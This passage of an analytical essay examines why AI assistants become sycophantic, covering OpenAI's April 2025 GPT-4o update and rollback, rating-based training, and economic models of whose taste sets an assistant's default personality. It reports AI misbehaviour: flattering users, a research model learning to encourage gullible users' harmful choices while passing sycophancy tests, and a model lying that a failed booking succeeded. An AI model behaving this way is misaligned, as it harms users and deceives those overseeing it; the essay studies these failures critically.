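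The derivation shows what can happen, but the evidence about real systems is weaker, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes it as mostly observational. Researchers have seen some kinds of sycophancy increase after this training, but often can't tell whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or an interaction between them is responsible.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings each judge a single answer instead of comparing two. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which of the two a user would click. Lambert thinks this would be unusual but quite possible, and such a model could easily have been too simple a training target. Reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise, and it is easier for a model to compliment a user than to produce a correct proof.

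### The April 2025 update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing an update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions of the update using slightly different training recipes, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in an A/B test of these versions, users preferred the answers from one that employees came to call HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

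Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true, since concerns raised in a Slack channel may not appear in a test report, but it is unclear how much the people who approved the launch had heard.

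The launch process also had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have backed up the team's impression, even though OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophantic behaviour. Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to weigh good figures against a few people's unease, and it decided on the basis of the figures.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it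 began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. They included new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. The update had also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This fits the theory above, in which a second signal can cancel out users' preference for agreement until someone changes the weights.

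It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company seemed to be using them to influence the model in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI had said in its first post about the update that it ordinarily uses these ratings, among other things, to teach its models. The change may have been that it used them directly as a reward, or that it gave them more weight. OpenAI has not said how much weight they had.

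Users went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, whose behaviour OpenAI called more balanced. However, Altman, the chief executive, had complained in a post quoted by Willison that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people got a personality that Altman disliked. Combining personality and capability changes in one update also makes test results hard to interpret, since users who come back more often may be responding to the improved coding ability.

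Nobody has published who the complainers were, so we can't tell whether the episode fits the usual account of the conflict, in which ordinary testers enjoy the warmth and a small group of experts hates it. Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, warns that developers on Twitter don't represent most of OpenAI's users, and that only OpenAI knows how the rest took to the new personality. Goedecke, who works at a company that builds AI tools, also suspects that engineers objected because the flattery was clumsy, and that they would have missed subtler flattery. The users who complained got the decision reversed within days, even though the averages had supported it.

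### How an average hides a minority

OpenAI has never published how much better HH did than its rivals, how many people tried it or how long the test ran. It also hasn't said whether nearly all the testers liked HH or only a slim majority did, or whether reactions differed between free and paying users or between people with work and personal requests. "More likely to come back" could mean a large increase or a fraction of a percentage point, because a test with enough users can detect very small differences.

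One version can win clearly overall even when one group of users strongly disagrees. In an invented example, 90% of users are mainstream users and 10% are power users. If 60% of the mainstream users but only 30% of the power users prefer the warmer of two versions, 57% of all users prefer it.

| Group | Votes for the warmer version, one vote per user | Votes for it if power users rate five times as often |
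|---|---|---|
| Mainstream users | 54 of 90 | 54 of 90 |
| Power users | 3 of 10 | 15 of 50 |
| Everyone | 57 of 100 (57%) | 69 of 140 (49%) |

The warmer version wins with 57% if the company counts each user once, although seven in ten power users prefer the other version. With the same preferences, it loses if the company counts every rating instead. This happens whenever power users rate more than four and a half times as often as everyone else. OpenAI says it looks at "aggregate metrics", which could mean either way of counting.

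Frequent raters could just as well push in the other direction. Suppose the 10% were heavy personal users instead, and nine in ten of them preferred the warmer version. The warmer version would then win with 63% if each user counted once and with 71% if each rating did. Neither count measures how strongly people feel, so a vote from someone who barely notices a compliment counts as much as a vote from someone who can't stand it.

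Averages also hide differences in real data. If Anthropic had looked only at Claude's overall rate of sycophancy in guidance conversations, it would have missed how much higher the rate was in conversations about spirituality and relationships.

Training on users' ratings can also make a model treat a minority of users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage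 them, while it gave everyone else proper advice. The manipulative models often scored little or no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training.

Real people rarely reveal their weaknesses so plainly, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the 2% is not a threshold for ChatGPT. Still, a model trained on all users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn to flatter the people who reward flattery, rather than settling on one compromise personality. This would hardly show up in an A/B test that averages over all users.

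### Who clicks

Nobody outside the companies knows whether power users rate responses more often than other users do. Lambert thinks people click thumbs-down out of frustration, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, and would not be surprised if those clicks correlated with engagement bait. If so, programmers' ratings would mostly be complaints about broken code, and positive feedback on the assistant's manner would come from people who were enjoying the chat.

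The best public evidence comes from conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed the AI a moral judgement or a personal decision. In some, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind more often than to the average rated conversation, and this held across subject areas.

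These were people's real ratings of their own conversations, which the laboratory experiments lacked. But each rating covered a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer the user liked. The same users might also have rated a franker assistant just as highly. Severe cases are also rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data over the year, and they suggest a possible reason unrelated to users' tastes. As models improve, fewer people click thumbs-down because an answer failed, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. If so, thumbs ratings will increasingly reflect a model's manner rather than its competence.

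A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also always comes from the person who asked the question. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The candle seller dreams of quitting a job and can't judge the arithmetic calmly, but a paid rater comparing the replies can. Paid raters can still reward sycophancy, though. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing human comparisons in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

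Users also can't give low ratings for failures they don't see. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Admitting the error tended to get the model a bad rating, so it learned to lie and say the booking had gone through.

### Short tests and slow annoyance

Vox writer Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, compared the update to New Coke, the sweeter 1985 recipe that beat the old one in taste tests and then caused a customer revolt. Piper guessed that flattering answers win a side-by-side comparison but become unbearable when they are everywhere. OpenAI similarly admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

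The timing only partly fits this explanation. Complaints started immediately, and OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH by Sunday, so two days of HH can hardly have worn people out. Some may already have been tired of sycophancy, since Goedecke writes that people had been mocking OpenAI's models for it for months. Publicity probably mattered too, because testers see only their own conversations, whereas after a launch everyone can read the most ridiculous replies from millions of users' conversations.

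A longer test might not have caught the problem either. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the affirming assistant kept its appeal for three weeks, and HH's testers were returning daily, so their approval went beyond preferring one answer over another. Bing, Google and Facebook have run much longer experiments to look for delayed effects, but a longer test helps only if dissatisfied people eventually leave or complain.

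Some of the people ChatGPT served worst did neither. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalised and three died. GG was the default for much of the spring and summer of 2025. During those months, some users came back daily for many hours, and they would have looked satisfied in a count of returning users.

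Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use it more. Either way, a product team can't treat a rise in usage as proof that users are better off.

### The memory profiles

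Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has described how users' reactions can change a model without any vote. When his team was introducing memory, which lets an assistant carry information from one conversation to the next, it planned to let users see and edit the profiles the model had written about them. Users were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team had to hide the profiles. Parakhin gave this as the reason for "this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF".

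The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* reports that Parakhin fought with the team over the issue until they produced Parakhin's own profile, which Parakhin said "triggered me something awful". Parakhin added that a model trained to be sycophantic stays that way even if the user turns memory off, and that keeping a separate, franker model is too expensive.

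The Decoder treats Parakhin's remarks as being about ChatGPT, but according to Willison, Parakhin was talking about Bing. The remarks are therefore good evidence of how one product team reacted, but poor evidence of why OpenAI's model flattered people in 2025. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions profiles. OpenAI says only that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

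In a later study, researchers at MIT collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model and tested how such context affected five models. Past conversation made four of the five more agreeable, and a condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the greatest effect. The profile itself encouraged agreement, so memory played a larger role than in Parakhin's account, where the company trained the model to be agreeable because users couldn't bear their profiles.

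If Parakhin's account is right, cost shaped the outcome as much as taste did. Some users took offence at a few blunt words about themselves, and because a second model was too expensive, users who would have welcomed the bluntness also got the flattering model.

### How much can one test do?

There is a good argument that A/B tests deserve little of the blame. A test that decides whether to launch a model gives the company at most one bit of information, and picking the best of eight candidates gives three. A few major updates a year therefore yield perhaps a dozen bits, far too few to specify a personality. Reinforcement learning scores huge numbers of individual answers, so it can shape a model's manner in detail. On this argument, HH learned to flatter in training, and the A/B test merely failed to filter this out.

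That is probably right about where the flattery came from, but a single choice matters a good deal when the candidates differ in how much they flatter. It also matters that HH's training and test both relied on users' approval. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up clicks will do well in a test that counts them, so the test could not independently check the training. Overruling the vibe check did so much harm because the vibe check could have provided that independent check.

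Small choices add up, because engineers who know which metrics decide a launch have reason to build the next candidate on whatever raised those metrics last time. Companies may also run A/B tests more often. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for running them.

Lambert doubts that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model addictive. The people who train models' behaviour at the leading labs told Lambert that they did not consider user retention at all. This is compatible with what Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard about the importance of users returning daily. Retention will still affect the model if the people who choose between finished versions consider it, even if the trainers do not.

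Lambert makes a different criticism, that many people in the labs use clever prompts or special model versions and so lose touch with what the average user gets. Their habits are closer to those of power users. If their tastes are also closer, a company that gives more weight to vibe checks also gives more weight to power users, even though no one has decided to favour them.

### What OpenAI changed

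After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over personality problems, as well as faults such as deception and made-up facts, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations, take spot checks more seriously and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers may catch problems that a random sample misses, but people who sign up to test software are unlikely to resemble mainstream users.

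OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, provides the clearest sign of a change in training. OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, so training now directly penalised flattery. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less so for paying users.

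Those last two figures are a rare public result broken down by type of user. They measure how the model behaved towards each group, not how much each group liked it, but they show that OpenAI can split an A/B test this way. The baseline was that summer's GPT-4o, so the figures don't show how bad HH was. A model trained against an automatic score may also learn to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the score detects. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

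OpenAI soon used its new measurements to check a change of tone. After users called GPT-5 too formal, it made the model warmer with phrases such as "Good question" and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that quotes the announcement, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in responses. The developer was objecting to the phrasing, so OpenAI could still be right that the model agreed with people no more than before.

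OpenAI has been vaguer about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, but it did not say that it had stopped using the ratings as a reward. It also said that it cares less about how much time users spend than about whether they get done what they came for, though it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, in a "Code Orange" memo, Turley set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

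## How churn and switching costs decide whose taste sets the default

A company that aims for 5% more daily users counts everyone equally, whether they pay nothing or $200 a month. A company focused on revenue would give far more weight to the $200 subscriber, and one worried about cancellations would give the most weight to the users closest to leaving. Each goal can lead to a different default personality, even if users' tastes stay the same.

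### A weighted average of tastes

Suppose a company must choose one level of warmth, *w*, between 0 (entirely businesslike) and 1 (as warm as possible). Its users belong to segments. A segment has *n* users, each of whom brings in a margin of *m* dollars a month, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving them. Everyone in the segment would like warmth level *a*. If they get it, a share *r* of them stay for another month. If they don't, fewer stay:

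retention = *r* − *c*(*w* − *a*)²

The number *c* measures how readily the segment leaves over tone. The loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch hardly matters, and doubling a mismatch quadruples the loss.

The margin that the company keeps next month is the sum, over all segments, of *nm*[*r* − *c*(*w* − *a*)²]. At the best level of warmth the derivative of this sum is zero, so the sum of *nmc*(*w* − *a*) must be zero, which gives:

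best *w* = (sum of *nmca*) / (sum of *nmc*)

This is an average of the segments' preferred levels, weighted by *n* × *m* × *c*. The base rate *r* drops out, so a segment gets no extra weight for being loyal or for leaving for reasons unrelated to tone.

In an invented example, the company has 90 mainstream users who prefer a warmth of 0.8 and bring in $1 each, and 10 power users who prefer 0.2 and bring in $20 each. At first, both groups have *c* = 0.05. The other rows change one thing at a time.

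| Case | Mainstream weight | Power-user weight | Best warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups can leave easily | 90 × 1 × 0.05 = 4.5 | 10 × 20 × 0.05 = 10 | 0.39 |
| Power users are locked in (*c* = 0.01) | 4.5 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Mainstream users are locked in (*c* = 0.01) | 0.9 | 10 | 0.25 |
| The company counts active users, not money | 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.74 |

Each group's taste is the same in every row. Power users are a tenth of the customers, but they pull the default most of the way towards their own preference as long as they pay well and can leave. If they stop paying well or can no longer leave, the default becomes much warmer.

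The company has less at stake than the range of answers suggests. At 0.39, dissatisfaction with tone costs it about $1.12 a month out of a total margin of $290, rising to $2.93 at 0.74. These losses build up because people who leave also stop paying in later months, but a company with another reason to prefer a cooler or warmer default could probably afford them.

The compromise depends on the squared term. If retention fell in proportion to the mismatch, the best level would be a weighted median. With only two segments, that would be the level the heavier segment prefers, which is 0.2 in the first row and 0.8 in the second.

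### The customer who might leave

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed how a monopolist chooses its product's quality. As Veiga, Weyl and White explain in *Multidimensional Platform Design* (2017), an improvement lets the firm raise its price only by what the improvement is worth to marginal customers, meaning those who would buy or leave in response to a small change. People who would have bought the product anyway may love or hate the improvement, but their feelings don't affect what the firm can charge.

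Veiga and Weyl's general result is that the most profitable design caters to marginal users rather than average ones. In the warmth formula, *n* × *c* stands in for the number of marginal users, so a thousand devotees with *c* = 0.001 count for less (1) than fifty waverers with *c* = 0.05 (2.5).

Marginal users also differ in how valuable they are. Veiga and colleagues call a feature's tendency to attract the valuable ones its sorting effect, which *m* represents in the formula. In their theory, users can add value by making the product better for other users, as well as by paying for it. A programmer whose corrections help train the next model might be worth more to an AI company than the subscription fee.

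Ivan Vendrov's essay *The Tyranny of the Marginal User* (2023) applies the idea to consumer apps and introduced many people in technology to it. Vendrov argues that a company that judges itself by daily active users gains nothing from delighting people who already open its app every day. It gains by attracting people who might not open it, and they have little patience and no interest in advanced features. Successive redesigns therefore suit these people at the expense of those who loved the app.

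Vendrov's marginal user is a casual one because the company counts active users, which pushes the default to 0.74 in the example above. If the company counts revenue instead, the marginal user who matters most is a power user thinking of cancelling an expensive plan.

In *eternalizing septembers*, Lal turns Vendrov's argument into a formal model and suggests that a chatbot's "slop dial" could be its obsequiousness and verbosity. Hobbyists value having the service but don't use it much. Other users care less about having it but use it heavily once they do. A company that sells only subscriptions turns the dial up cautiously, because it loses a full fee for every hobbyist it drives away. Once it also sells advertising, its revenue grows with hours of use, so it will give up several hobbyists for one heavy user. Lal saw OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o as a worrying hint that this was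 happening.

The conclusion assumes that the people who value the product most use it least, an assumption Lal flags as important. That may hold for a social network, but it fits AI assistants badly, since programmers who run several Codex agents at once are among the heaviest users. In Lal's model, charging purely by usage is the worst arrangement for hobbyists. If programmers are the heaviest users, it would also give the company a strong reason to please them.

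### Customers who can't easily leave

*c* may be low because people don't care much about tone, or because they do care but would lose too much by moving. Klemperer (2005) writes in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that a switching cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another, such as learning a program's commands or collecting an airline's frequent-flyer miles.

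*Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes how companies compete fiercely for new customers, with introductory offers and price wars, because lock-in will give them power over those customers later. Klemperer calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff". In the simplest theory the early bargain exactly compensates for the later rip-off, but in most theoretical models customers end up worse off. Klemperer admits that there was little convincing real-world evidence when the survey appeared.

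A company with one price for everyone can't separate the two stages, so it has to compromise between charging existing customers more and attracting new ones. A default personality requires a similar compromise because veterans and newcomers get the same one. The warmth formula can include newcomers as another segment, with *c* now measuring how much tone affects their decision to join. If the company in the example hopes to attract another 90 mainstream users as sensitive and profitable as the first 90, the mainstream weight doubles and the best level rises from 0.39 to 0.48.

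When a company raises its price, lock-in hurts every customer. A change in the assistant's tone is different because users disagree about how warm it should be. Lock-in then hurts only the users whose tastes the company can now neglect, and others may find that the assistant suits them better than before.

Klemperer also describes a "fat-cat" effect. A company with many captive customers charges more because it gains more from them than from winning new ones, which makes it easier for rivals to compete. Similarly, a company that neglects its power users' tastes would leave room for a rival with a plainer assistant.

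The formula also leaves out complaints. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving (exit) or protesting (voice). He expected voice to matter more where exit is difficult. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, tested this on complaints about local telephone service as competition grew. They show that in theory harder exit could lead to either more or fewer complaints, but their data gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture.

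Locked-in power users may therefore have more influence than their weight of 2 in the table suggests. Public complaints got the April 2025 update withdrawn even though the figures on returning users favoured it. A programmer with a large following reaches more people with a complaint than someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes, and retention figures don't measure that influence.

Hirschman also observed that the customers who care most about quality, and whose complaints would be most useful, are likely to leave first. If half the power users in the example left, the best level for the remaining users would rise from 0.39 to 0.48, giving the other half more reason to leave. Some of the harshest critics would also stop contributing ratings for training the next model.

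### What a user is worth

Applying the formula to a real assistant requires *n*, *m* and *c* for each segment. The margins surely differ by more than in the example, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list plans from Free to Pro 500, which costs $500 a month.

However, users who pay more may not bring in more profit, because they also run more expensive tasks. If the power users in the example paid $20 but cost $16 to serve, their margin would be $4 and the best warmth would be 0.62, the same as if they were locked in. If they cost more than they paid, the company would profit from giving the assistant a personality that drove them away. No AI company publishes its margins by type of user.

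OpenAI doesn't seem sure that its highest-paying subscribers will stay. According to its release notes, it told subscribers to the $200 plan in September 2026 that it was reducing their allowance for its Work and Codex tools. A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans. OpenAI didn't give a reason, but it would have had little need to do this if it had been sure these customers were locked in. It was competing for them by offering more usage, which it could do without settling any argument about tone.

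### How many subscribers leave

The best public evidence on cancellations comes from an October 2026 working paper by the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports their finding that people who pay for AI often switch or cancel. They used data on 114 billion card transactions by 174 million American consumers, according to *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026). In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which makes Grok.

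About 45% of OpenAI's subscribers were still paying a year after their first payment, compared with 33% of xAI's, 30% of Anthropic's and 25% of Google's, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70%. OpenAI lost 23% of its subscribers in the first month and must then have lost an average of just under 5% a month to reach 45% after a year, so new subscribers are by far the most likely to leave.

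Other estimates are higher. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, from the venture capital firm a16z, puts twelve-month retention at 68% for paying ChatGPT users and 57% for paying Gemini users. In January 2025, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* reported that 71% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers stayed for six months. The a16z figures cover only the most recent subscribers, which may explain part of the gap. The sources may also differ in whether they count as retained someone who cancels and later returns.

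These are all estimates of *r*, which dropped out of the formula. A company can lose half its subscribers every year without any of them leaving because of the assistant's manner. The formula depends on how much retention changes when the tone changes, and outsiders only have estimates of how people respond to other changes.

Price and capability both affect which assistant people pay for. Egan and colleagues estimate that a company that raised its price by 1% would lose about 4.6% of its paying users (an elasticity of about −4.6). In the month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the share of users who switch to it from a rival or resubscribe rises by about 25%. Faisal reports that Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) suggests that people see chatbots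 as interchangeable, so pricing and integration with other products may decide who keeps customers.

The price elasticity shows that tone could matter. If an irritating manner bothered subscribers to a $20 plan as much as a $1 price increase, the company would lose nearly a quarter of them at that elasticity. Whether people would pay a dollar to avoid flattery is unknown, but researchers could find out.

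In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and had them choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and data policies. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations and $2.97 a month to keep those conversations out of training. Running the same experiment with a "praise" setting, separately on programmers and on people who want company, would give the first real estimates of how the two groups' values of *c* compare.

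The closest evidence so far is what users complain about. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, recruited mostly through Reddit technology forums and professional networks. About four in five used AI daily or almost daily, and developers were the largest occupational group, so the sample probably has a far larger share of power users than the general public does. Of 170 answers to a question about the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models, 38 concerned made-up information, 13 wordiness and only 5 sycophancy.

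This count is a problem for the usual account of the conflict. Power users may well dislike flattery, as the programmer on the Tildes forum does, but a company loses them only if they dislike it enough to leave. The count may understate how much flattery bothered people, because they were asked for their biggest frustration and OpenAI had already reduced sycophancy by then. Still, if flattery were driving many power users away, more than five people in 170 would probably have mentioned it.

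### Using several assistants at once

Many people use several assistants, but the formula only allows for staying or leaving. Awan and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents had used two or more in the past six months, and the average was nearly three. They conclude that switching costs are negligible because a user can open another browser tab.

Zou's survey, weighted to resemble American AI users as a whole, supports a more cautious conclusion. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. The others who had tried a second assistant were mostly experimenting.

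People who divide their tasks among assistants often use a different one for technical work. Claude is the main assistant for only 7% of users in Zou's survey, but for 33% of those who use AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Claude's main users are also the most likely to rely on several assistants (51%, compared with 38% of Gemini's), and they give habit the lowest rating as a reason for their choice. This suggests that people with demanding work switch assistants more easily, which would raise their *c* and their influence. But Zou didn't ask about tone, and these users may have chosen Claude because it writes better code.

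Dividing tasks between assistants also makes users' dissatisfaction harder for a company to detect. A programmer who finds ChatGPT too effusive about code might move the coding to Claude and keep ChatGPT for recipes and holiday plans. OpenAI still counts this person as a retained user, perhaps a daily one. The only sign of the change is that the remaining requests are more personal, and a company that looked at them would conclude that its customers want a chattier assistant.

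Free users may behave differently from subscribers. Egan and colleagues found that subscribers move to new flagship models, whereas Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), based on mobile-app data for seven assistants up to December 2025, found little evidence that assistants grow at each other's expense; big launches had mostly brought new people into the market. If both are right, a company that wants paying users has to take them from rivals, while one that wants users of any kind can find them among people who have never used an assistant. These newcomers have no assistant to give up, so their first impression matters a lot.

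TNW (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT still retained new sign-ups better than Claude did, though the gap was closing.

### Memory and the cost of moving

An assistant that remembers its user is harder to leave. According to *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a person who switches loses the tailored memory, the time spent teaching the assistant their preferences, and the feeling of talking to someone who knows them. When the memories are intimate, the paper argues, the loss becomes psychological as well as practical. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls AI memory the most potent lock-in mechanism ever created. Neither paper measures how many people stay because of memory.

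Some evidence suggests that paying users value memory. Simo wrote that many Plus and Pro subscribers call better memory one of the most valuable parts of ChatGPT. Memory is also tied to the account rather than the person. When OpenAI let people switch between two ChatGPT accounts on their phones in October 2026, each account kept its own memory and chats.

If memory mainly locks in the people who pay most, the second row of the table applies, and the default becomes warmer than power users would like. But memory may not do much to keep power users from switching. A programmer's most important context is the code, which is in files that any assistant can read. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a divorce has no similar files to give a rival. If memory mostly locks in people who use the assistant for personal matters, the third row fits better, and lock-in makes the default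 cooler, leaving the people most attached to the assistant with the least say over its manner.

Users who confide in an assistant would have more say if they were attached to its manner. They might be reluctant to lose its memory but still leave if its personality changed, because it would no longer feel like the same assistant. For these users, memory lowers *c* and attachment to the tone raises it, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

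Switching costs are easier to measure for developers who build on AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly. An AI provider can store the processed form of a long conversation, called a cache, and charge much less to continue it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending the whole history to another provider cost about 13 times as much as continuing with the same one for a history of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and about 26 times as much for 200,000.

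This lock-in lasts only as long as the cache. When neither provider had the history stored, the new one was 44% to 47% cheaper, so the extra cost of moving came entirely from losing the cache discount. The experiment used only one pair of inexpensive Chinese models. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee don't pay these charges.

Rivals have an interest in making memory portable. Anthropic lets users import it into Claude by pasting a prompt into their old assistant that asks it to write out what it has stored about them, then giving the answer to Claude. This takes minutes, but it moves a summary rather than years of conversations, and it relies on the old assistant to give a full account. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will take over most of the labour of switching, leaving context that companies don't let customers export as the only private lock-in.

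Importing a profile may also make the new assistant more sycophantic, since profiles of this kind made models more agreeable in the MIT study. A person who switches to a franker assistant and imports the old one's notes could lose some of the benefit of switching.

The law helps users move some of this context between providers. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) notes that AI providers are subject to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Privacy Rights Act, and that users can change provider or run an open model on their own computer. The GDPR gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided and to pass it to another company. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, this right covers what people typed but not what a company inferred from it.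 A user could therefore take their conversations but not the profile the assistant built from them, unless the company chose to include it.

### Tastes that move and flattery that nobody notices

The formula treats each segment's preferred warmth as fixed, but people get used to the warmth they are given. Suppose the company in the example counts active users and sets the default at 0.74. Over the next year, everyone's preferred level moves halfway towards that default, so mainstream users now prefer 0.77 and power users 0.47. If the company then decides to maximise money instead, the best level will be 0.56, up from 0.39 a year earlier. The first default has partly created the preferences that now support it, and researchers who surveyed users again would report those preferences as what customers want.

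Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who had tried another assistant first. Habit could explain the gap, but so could selection, since people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it. Users' tastes can also change, as when TechRadar's interviewees grew tired of validation. A company that based its default on their early preferences would have made the assistant too warm for their later ones.

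A harder problem is that *c* captures only what users notice. They can tell whether an assistant is warm and leave if they dislike it. But if the warmth also makes its answers less accurate, only users who catch the errors become more likely to leave because of them. Programmers find out when they run their code, while the candle seller may not find out until the rent is due, and may never connect the problem with the assistant's advice.

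## What users did when ChatGPT became less flattering

To measure *c*, a company would have to make its assistant less flattering for some users and count how many left. Nobody has published such an experiment. The closest public substitute began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), so many people had never known ChatGPT to sound any other way.

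As a test it was uncontrolled. OpenAI kept no public comparison group on the old model, and it changed much more than the flattery.

### What changed at the launch

OpenAI measured a large fall in sycophancy with GPT-5. On the test messages, GPT-5's main model scored little more than a third as high as GPT-4o, and the version that reasons before answering scored lower still, at 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% to 75% less common.

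These figures don't measure how different ChatGPT felt to users. The scores come from messages chosen because they could draw out a bad response, so GPT-4o's score of 0.145 doesn't mean that it flattered people in one out of seven ordinary conversations. The A/B figures come from ordinary traffic, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. A 75% fall would be much more noticeable if it went from 40% of answers to 10% than if it went from 4% to 1%.

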